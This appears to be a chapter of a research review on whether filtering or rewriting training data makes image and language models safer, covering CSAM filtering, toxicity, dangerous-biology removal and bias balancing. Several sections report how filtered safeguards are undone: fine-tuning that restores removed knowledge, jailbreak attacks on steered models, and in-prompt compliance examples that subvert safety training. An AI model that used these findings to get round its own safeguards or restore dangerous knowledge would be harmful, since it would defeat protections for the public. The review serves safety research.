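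Testing whether these models could produce abuse images would have been illegal and unethical, so the team tested whether they could produce pictures of a child wearing glasses instead. Like abuse images, these pictures combine two concepts, one of which the filter had targeted. Paid raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made these pictures only slightly harder to obtain. With a filtered model, a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of success, up to about ten more than with an unfiltered model, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an article from Creţu's research centre. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such images harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

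Counting attempts may understate the filter's effect, because a picture counted as a success if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. Raters also judged the children in pictures from the filtered models to be at least six years older, on average, than those from the unfiltered models.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that even perfect filtering offers no protection for open-weight models, because anyone who can alter a model can train the missing concept back into it. To imitate perfect filtering, they tested a published image generator with a cartoon character created after the generator was trained. They could not get the original model to draw the character, but the model could draw it after further training.

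#### Side effects

Removing images of children also removes the other things those images show. When asked for a picture of a mother, the models trained on filtered data drew women who looked older. The model trained on the larger filtered dataset had more trouble drawing a playground, and it more often drew women and mothers in an artistic style instead of as photographs. That dataset consisted only of pictures with human faces, so most of its playground pictures probably included children before filtering.

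A filter that made fewer mistakes solved some of the problems in models trained on the larger dataset, but it created new ones in models trained on the smaller dataset, which became worse at drawing playgrounds. Some of the loss therefore comes from removing pictures of children, not just from removing other pictures by mistake.

A standard image quality score detected almost none of these changes. Friedrich and colleagues relied mainly on similar overall scores, so their result on image quality is less reassuring. Their filter removed far fewer images and probably did less damage, but a developer could check by testing the subjects that most often appear alongside the removed subjects. Image filters can also change which groups of people a model learns to draw.

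#### How far the stand-in can be trusted

Nobody knows how well the experiment's test case, a child wearing glasses, represents unlawful images. Glasses change the face but not the body, and a combination that is harder to generate might also be harder to restore after filtering. If so, filtering would protect better than the experiment suggests.

However, Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective for commercial models than in the experiment. Commercial developers train on far more images, so the same detection rate would leave many more pictures of children in the corpus, and larger models are better at combining concepts.

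They also kept images of glasses, which stood in for sexual images, so the results do not show what would happen if a developer removed sexual images instead, or removed both. Experience with Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that a filter for sexual images is also incomplete.

### Average users and determined ones

Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a generator produces an unsafe picture across thousands of prompts, while Creţu and colleagues measured how many attempts someone needs to get one. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same filter.

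In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, 22.8% of the prompts that sought unsafe images succeeded with the unfiltered model and 18.3% with the filtered model. At those rates, a user would need 12 attempts with the unfiltered model and 15 with the filtered one for a 95% chance of at least one success. As with random samples, the number of attempts is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up, where r is the success rate. This assumes that every attempt uses a new prompt picked at random from the experiment's list.

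The filter therefore prevents a fifth of the unsafe pictures, and a persistent user needs three more attempts to get one. Preventing a fifth is worthwhile for a company that wants fewer violent or sexual pictures on its service, especially since the filtering was cheap. For CSAM, the number of attempts is the better measure because a single success is a serious harm. Neither study found strong protection by that measure.

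The studies also seem to disagree about whether filtering training data protects open-weight models. Friedrich and colleagues consider training data one of the more durable safeguards for these models, because people who download them can switch off the prompt filters and output checks. Creţu and colleagues found no protection. Both can be right, because filtering still limits what a model generates as downloaded, but not what it generates after further training. The fine-tuning on safe pictures showed that even well-meaning users may undo much of the benefit.

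With a closed model, the developer can add other safeguards, such as refusing certain prompts, checking images before users see them and suspending accounts. A dozen attempts might give the developer enough time to notice someone who is looking for illegal images. Filtering could therefore be more useful with these safeguards than it appears on its own, but Creţu and colleagues did not test them together.

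## Does removing toxic or dangerous text make language models safer?

The effect on safety depends on what the developer removes. A language model trained without text on dangerous biology knows less about it, and doesn't regain that knowledge even after substantial further training. Removing insults and hate speech makes a model less abusive at the end of pretraining, but may make it harder to correct afterwards. Most of the public evidence comes from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

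### What toxicity filters gain and lose

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. To filter out toxic text, they scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed those above a cutoff. Their copy of C4 included the pages that C4's original blocklist had removed.

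The team measured how often each model produced toxic text in response to provocative prompts. They also fine-tuned the models to recognise toxic text and tested them on four sets of examples. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the team's full copy of C4.

| Documents removed | Share of documents left | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
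| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word on the blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

A cutoff of 0.5 seems a good compromise, since it reduced toxic output by a third and recognition of toxic text by less than 2%. Besides deleting harmless writing by and about minorities, as such filters do, the strictest filter lowered accuracy on the hardest of the four recognition tests from 84.2% to 75.6%. That drop matters to a company that wants to use the model to moderate comments. The smaller corpus can't fully explain it, because removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved recognition.

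Scores on unrelated questions also fell, by 2.7% with the strictest filter, possibly because it had removed two-fifths of the documents.

The true gains may be somewhat smaller than the table shows. Perspective was used both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever Perspective happens to flag. A model with a lower toxicity score also doesn't necessarily produce fewer stereotypes.

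By contrast, removing the documents that a quality classifier rated as badly written increased toxic output by 7 to 11%. Removing the best-written documents also increased it, by about 10%, so the researchers couldn't explain the result by quality alone.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Most people only use a model after post-training, so its toxicity at the end of pretraining may matter less than how well the developer can correct it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text makes correction easier. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

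The researchers corrected the model mainly by steering, which changes its internal calculations while it writes. They found the direction in which the model's internal numbers shift when a text is toxic, then pushed the numbers the other way in 30 attention heads, the components that pass information between words.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts. The last column shows how badly each model predicted ordinary web text, so a higher number means steering did more damage.

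| Model | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen prompts) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

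Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but with weak steering it was less toxic on both sets of prompts, and prediction error barely increased.

The advantage is less clear with stronger steering, which damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. It is fairer to compare settings with similar errors, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

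The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers instead of steering them. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 38.9 for the clean model to 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 26.9 with 15%, then rose to 29.3 with 20%. When they trained on example answers only, the 4chan text made little difference.

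#### Why toxic text might help

The proposed explanation is that models store concepts in overlapping ways. Researchers often picture a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with that of a harmless concept, steering the model away from toxicity damages the harmless concept too.

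Li and colleagues measure this overlap as the entanglement of a concept *i*:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

Here, each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The researchers trained a toy model to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. As they added examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement fell towards the average for the common ones.

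In the full-sized models, the researchers instead tested how well a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the numbers in each attention head. Its average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the clean model. But the 4chan model also had more heads where accuracy was very high, and steering uses only the heads where accuracy is highest. The comparison doesn't explain why steering worked best at 10% 4chan text, because it left out the models between 0% and 25%.

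#### How far the result reaches

Li and colleagues trained each mix only twice, on at most 26 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what the Olmo 3 team used for pretraining. Nobody knows whether the best share of toxic text for a large commercial model would be 10%, 1% or zero.

The experiment also used a forum full of abuse, which is a much more concentrated source of toxic text than the ordinary web pages most developers must decide whether to filter. The "clean" text came from C4, which Elazar and colleagues' audit showed also contains toxic text.

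Another problem is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the steering and use the more toxic model underneath. Li and colleagues did find that attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded less often against the steered 4chan model (38.5%) than against the steered clean model (46%). But they tried only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Rewriting harmful text

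A developer can also keep the information in a harmful document and change how the document presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and a language model to rewrite text scoring 1 to 3. One page, for example, showed a postcard of a lynching with hardly any comment. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

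The researchers turned text scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then used a language model to turn these conversations into articles with moral lessons.

All models went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, even the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. Large differences appeared once the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety.

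| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safe text only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |

Deleting all the harmful text without replacing it made the model less safe by this measure. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Nearly all of the improvement came from text that the researchers added, some of which was in effect early safety training.

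The moral lessons reduced the rate by only 2.1 points, less than the rewritten text or the refusals did, although the paper calls their effect the largest gain. The paper's text gives the final rate as 20.0%, while its charts show 23.0%. Even if 20.0% were correct, the moral lessons would have helped least.

The full method also puts a warning label inside harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a program looks one step ahead and drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the label. This cut the success rate to 8.3%, compared with about 30% when the labels were added only in post-training.

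Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models on safe text and added the rewritten text and refusals from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Immediately after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to complete harmful prompts, and those that received the additions after 20% or 60% were the least likely. Average scores on general tests stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, so no schedule did much harm to other abilities.

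This supports the earlier finding against filtering alone, but it isn't independent evidence, because the two teams share several members and used the same rewritten data.

Some developers combine filtering with separate safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. The developers then trained a second copy of the model for safety and transferred its behaviour to the final model.

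### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked better when the aim is to keep a model from learning about a subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They replaced the deleted documents with others to keep the corpus the same size, then trained a model from scratch.

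Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science fell from 33.7% for the unfiltered model to 30.8% for the filtered one. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction.

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly. The filter was therefore selective, but the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The researchers describe the model only as medium-sized and didn't test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt could restore what the filter had removed.

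Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still make a bad filter. They tested classifiers on documents written by a language model, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct. A large model with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned one scored 0.94. But when they added the large model as a second step after the small one, a model trained on the filtered corpus did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. The small classifier worked better alone. Real web pages probably differ too much from the artificial test documents, so developers have to train a model to find out whether a filter works.

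#### Trying to put the knowledge back

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a determined user could restore the knowledge missing from a model trained on filtered data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on risky biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the main corpus. A gentler version removed these documents only if a classifier also flagged them.

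O'Brien and colleagues took their test from the same collection of questions that Chen and colleagues used. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues first dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filter lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing.

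The average score on four general tests hardly changed (56.1% without the filter, 55.5% with it). Even the version with the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Such averages can hide a loss of useful knowledge. The list of terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which often occur in ordinary medical writing. In one of the team's checks, only 44% of the documents the list flagged were about risky biology. A hospital might therefore want a model trained with the less strict filter.

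The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of papers on risky biology, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as long as models protected only in post-training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid the other models' protection. Friedrich and colleagues' image generators were much more fragile under harmless fine-tuning.

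O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to get, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Building the question set and its accompanying collection of papers, both fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000.

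#### Information in the prompt

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. In one test, a language model wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what the filter had removed, although the user could often find it without the model.

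Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and put the information in its prompt.

The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because a company could train the model without papers on dangerous biology and give only approved researchers access to a library of those papers.

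The team also tried to reduce the models' knowledge further by adding papers with false biology to the training text. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised test scores, possibly because the models still learned from the false papers what a plausible answer looks like.

These tests all measure factual knowledge, but building a weapon also takes practical skill. The results therefore don't show how much harder filtering would make it for a real attacker to build one.

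### Removing words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few sentences of dangerous information, and language models can learn from passages that short. Radford and colleagues noticed in 2019 that GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep the dangerous sentences or delete the harmless text around them too.

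Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much dangerous ability, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A small classifier identified the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced each one with a blank marker. In a milder version, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them.

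Removing tokens from the training data reduced models' knowledge of biology less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their performance on other subjects fell only slightly.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as wasted computing power. Their largest model trained with token removal used about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The figure of 7,000 seems to be an extrapolation, because the matching unfiltered model would be smaller than any they trained. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models.

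Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found a tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, but they used larger models, a different subject and other safeguards. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering's advantage over unlearning increased with model size.

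Developers may worry that a model trained on filtered data won't learn which questions to refuse, but the results depended on the filtering method. The researchers trained their models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model and still answered the others. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

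### Why facts and abuse respond differently

Removing medical text from training data can make a model better at refusing medical questions, but removing toxic text makes it harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first depends on knowledge and the second on propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model can't easily reconstruct it without them. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special information. A model can learn the necessary words from novels and news reports, and a few examples in a prompt can show it how to use them.

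To test this idea, they took two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, and tried to make them comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much easier to subvert with a prompt containing examples of compliance. These results fit the explanation, but they come from a single pair of small models.

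Rathi and Radford say refusal training worked so well in their experiment because a model that has never learned medicine can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar terms and refuse it without understanding them. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words, so a model needs examples to tell an insult from a joke or a quotation. In the experiment, the filtered models could distinguish medical from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore struggle to make such a model treat two removed subjects differently.

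The studies also measured different things, which may partly explain the conflict. Longpre and colleagues found less toxic output after filtering when they tested models without any correction, whereas Li and colleagues tested models after steering and found that filtering led to more toxic output. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of the teams removed both toxic text and dangerous facts from the same corpus and compared the effects.

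Many harmful uses of language models require little specialist knowledge. Writing a convincing scam email mainly requires fluent, friendly prose, which no developer would want to remove from a corpus. Writing malicious software requires more technical skill, but a model can learn much of that skill from ordinary programming text.

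## Does balancing a corpus make a model less biased?

Small language models choose stereotypes less often in standard tests if developers add gender-swapped copies of sentences to the corpus or delete toxic sentences. Changing the mix of sources has had less consistent effects. Better test scores may not lead to fairer decisions, because they poorly predict how a model treats people in practice.

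### Ways to balance text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word, with the gender swapped. For example, it keeps "She is a nurse" and adds "He is a nurse". In the invented corpus used to illustrate word association scores, "nurse" occurred in 300 sentences with "she" and 150 with "he". After augmentation, it would occur in 450 with each. Both pronouns would also be equally common overall, so the difference in association would disappear.

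*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants that take less compute because they don't enlarge the corpus. A developer can train on the swapped sentences alone, or swap the gendered words in randomly chosen sentences without keeping the originals.

Mechanical swapping produces some strange text. A sentence about a man with prostate cancer becomes one about a woman with prostate cancer, and a true statement about a country's first female president becomes false. In Spanish, articles and adjectives also have to change to match. Parihar and colleagues warn that training on such text can make a model worse at ordinary language. They use a larger language model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the results that are most ambiguous to the smaller model. They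 report less bias and no loss of language ability, but they used the method to fine-tune finished models, not to pretrain new ones.

Swapping gendered words also means choosing equal frequency as the reference, because it makes every statement apply to women and men equally often. This removes prejudices but also accurate patterns, some of which a medical model needs.

Random rewriting goes further by using a program to replace references to people's gender or race with randomly chosen ones. The aim is to break the link between a person's group and everything else in the text. Trhlik and colleagues split the BabyLM corpus into short pieces and applied this method, which changed gender in 79.0% of the pieces and race in 5.9%. In one, a girl called Catherine became a boy called Cameron. The program made people non-binary slightly more often than it made them women or men, so the gender mix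 in the rewritten text doesn't match any real population.

Reweighting, which the Olmo team used for computer code, changes how often a model trains on each document but leaves the text unchanged. This can correct representation bias but may worsen association bias. For example, if developers give more weight to documents about women, and most of those documents portray women as assistants, the model trains on that association more often.

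Developers can also delete toxic sentences, hoping that a model trained on less hostility towards a group will link the group with fewer bad traits.

### Experiments with small models

Researchers have to train a new model from scratch to test a change to a corpus properly. Trhlik and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training a small model similar to BERT on the BabyLM corpus. Each training run took about 30 processor-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

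The team measured bias with two common tests. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence. StereoSet works in much the same way, and on both tests a score of 50% means no overall preference. The team averaged the two scores and tested grammar and general knowledge separately.

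Models that were better at language tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine small models and 0.75 among 16 standard ones. A change to the corpus might therefore lower the bias score by making the model worse at language, so the team ran controls that added or removed the same number of ordinary sentences. The table summarises the results, which the paper plots as curves without giving exact values.

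| Change to the corpus | Bias score | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies added (59% more text) | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, almost normal in the end |
| Control: random sentences duplicated | Slightly lower | Same loss as with swapping |
| Toxic sentences deleted | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Control: as many non-toxic sentences deleted | Smaller drop, if any | Same loss as with toxic sentences deleted |
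| Toxic sentences rewritten by a language model | Barely lower | Slightly better |
| Group references rewritten at random | Lower than with swapping | Slightly better |

The controls are the most valuable part of the study because they show that swapping did not work merely by repeating text, and that deleting toxic sentences did not work merely by shrinking the corpus.

The toxic sentences were 3.39% of the corpus. The team read 200 of them and found the vast majority were toxic, so classifier errors are probably not a serious problem here. But the BabyLM corpus, even though it includes children's books, had about three times the share of toxic sentences found in the team's reconstruction of BERT's corpus. Deleting toxic sentences may achieve less in a corpus that has fewer of them.

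Trhlik and colleagues suspect that rewriting the toxic sentences had so little effect because the language model they used, Llama 3.3, brought its own style and biases into the corpus. Another possible reason is that they had told it to keep the meaning of each sentence, which would preserve stereotypes even if the wording became polite. In *Safety Pretraining*, rewriting harmful text worked better than deleting it, but that study measured how often models complied with harmful requests rather than how biased they were.

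Text written by a language model can carry bias even if it looks harmless. Cho, Kim and colleagues found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) that synthetic text could raise measured bias in three families of models, even after passing filters for mentions of the targeted group. A developer who uses a language model to balance a corpus therefore has to test the trained model as well as the text.

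#### How far the small models are a guide

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the swapping experiment with four random starting points and got consistent results. They report no such repeats for the toxic sentences, so that finding is less certain.

To check that their small model was a good stand-in for larger ones, the researchers applied several existing bias-reduction methods to it and to BERT. The changes in bias and language ability in the two models had a correlation of 0.98. This overstates how similar the models are, because the statistical method looks for the combination of measures that gives the highest correlation, and the researchers tried only a handful of bias-reduction methods. BERT is also small and old by current standards. The random rewriting provides better support, since it gave similar results in an earlier study of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that used about 800 times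 as much computing.

The small models fill in missing words in English sentences. They can't hold a conversation or assess a job application, so the team could not test whether the changes made decisions fairer. The team recommends using small models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger models.

### When models learn stereotypes

Yahia and colleagues tracked bias through the training of much larger models. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models included the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's models.

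The smallest OLMo 2 model acquired most of its bias in the first 6.82% of pretraining, while it was learning basic language. Its bias scores then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and through post-training. The researchers think the bias appeared early because a model learns language by learning which words occur together, and many stereotypes are patterns of this kind.

They found a correlation between stereotyped preferences and word associations in the corpus, which supports this explanation. The correlation was absent before training, consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards and largely persisted through post-training, even after the team adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This timing is consistent with the word associations having caused the model's stereotypes, but a correlation doesn't prove that they did.

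Post-training changed individual preferences in no clear direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

The team also looked for where these preferences arise inside the models. It scrambled the word that names the group, which weakened the preference for the stereotype, then restored the model's original activations (its internal values) at one point at a time to see where the preference came back. The same points mattered before and after post-training. Activations copied from the model before post-training restored the preference in the finished model about as well as the finished model's own, so post-training had left the underlying associations mostly intact.

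Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers have to tackle bias during pretraining, but their results only make this plausible. The bias score stayed stable later in training, presumably when the model was still seeing much the same associations as in the early text. Balanced text might still have lowered it. Trhlik and colleagues lowered the bias scores of finished models by training them further on gender-swapped Wikipedia text, though this slightly reduced their language ability.

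### Changing the mix of sources

Developers who balance a corpus mostly do so by choosing and filtering sources rather than editing sentences. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with 1 billion parameters, that differed only in their training data. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. A score of 50% is neutral on both benchmarks, so every model preferred stereotypes overall.

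Five of the models were trained on different mixes of two corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7. Varying the mix is a coarse form of reweighting, though nobody chose these mixes to reduce bias.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mix | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

On CrowS-Pairs, measured bias rises steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline. StereoSet shows no such trend, and its worst score comes from a mix, not from either corpus alone.

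Filtering for quality had equally uneven effects. The researchers compared models trained on whole corpora with models trained on the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest. The filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for a corpus that combines Falcon and Common Crawl text, but lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. It raised the StereoSet scores by 2.00 and 1.00 points, respectively.

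Some of these changes are due to chance. Ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data had CrowS-Pairs scores between 48.8% and 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. So two runs on identical data would often differ by one or two points, about as much as the fall of 1.85. The rise of 3.70 is harder to explain by chance, but it is one of many comparisons, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap.

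Scores for individual groups are even noisier. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, and the ten otherwise identical models differed by up to 19 points on them. Removing Reddit posts from Dolma brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race score in opposite directions on the two tests.

One filter did have a large effect. It kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline documents that a classifier rated most educational. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, and here the confidence intervals don't overlap. The StereoSet score also fell, by about two points. This may be because educational text contains fewer stereotypes, or because the model was trained on fewer informal sentences like those in CrowS-Pairs.

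### The bias amplification paradox

Balancing also requires counting the right part of the corpus. Researchers have often found that models exaggerate the biases in their data, even though training rewards them for matching it. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that much of this exaggeration came from an unfair comparison.

They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. They defined amplification as

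A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

But the training captions differed from the prompts because, on average, 59.5% of them stated the person's gender. Caption writers are more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% were women, exactly the same share as in the model's output.

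| Training images in the comparison | Average apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |

When the researchers used training captions as prompts, they found minimal amplification. They relied on CLIP to classify gender from appearance, and they excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training and generated images. Even so, the fall from 12.57 to 4.35 is large enough to cast doubt on any simple comparison between a corpus and a model's output.

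A developer could try to balance the corpus by adding photographs captioned "female engineer" until half of all the engineers in it are women. A user who asks the model for "an engineer" might still get mostly men, because the photographs without gender words in their captions would still show mostly men. The new photographs would probably help more if their captions just said "engineer".

### More text in a language

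Giving a language a larger share of the corpus should help a model write it well, but it may not reduce stereotypes. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level. Other language models recorded the traits each story added, and the team looked for combinations that were unusually common. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged which combinations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

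The models together produced 171 different harmful associations in Italian, 170 in Dutch, 157 in Arabic and 150 in English, although English has about 60 times as many pages in Common Crawl as Arabic. Across the ten languages, the correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its number of harmful associations was weak and not significant (0.18, p = 0.63). Ten languages are too few to rule out a real relationship. The British raters may also have overlooked stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, which would make the counts for languages such as Arabic and Hindi too low.

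The stereotypes differed between languages. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, the models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Balancing only the English part of a corpus may therefore leave many stereotypes in other languages untouched.

### New differences from post-training

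A balanced corpus also offers limited protection if the next stage of training treats groups differently. Researchers at Meta demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*). They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people, then applied reinforcement learning using a reward model, a program that scores answers according to what people tend to prefer.

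The training prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they mentioned a woman or a man, or a Black or a white person, so they were perfectly balanced between the groups. Gender or race was irrelevant to the request. The answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. The differences also grew in DiscrimEval, which tests a model on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differ only in their demographic details.

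One cause was the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. It could also score different kinds of answers higher for different groups, so the language model learned to answer those groups differently.

To counter this, Demir and colleagues swapped gender and race in the answers. For example, they reworded the answers to the prompt about a man to refer to a woman, and scored them alongside the answers to the prompt about a woman. They then adjusted the rewards to bring the two average scores closer together. In evaluations by three language models, this method produced the most consistent answers of those tested, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But none of the methods fully prevented the differences from growing.

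The experiment may overstate the problem for ordinary models, because the model it started with was unusually even-handed. The researchers describe that model as unhelpful, and a model that rarely gives useful answers has few chances to treat people differently.

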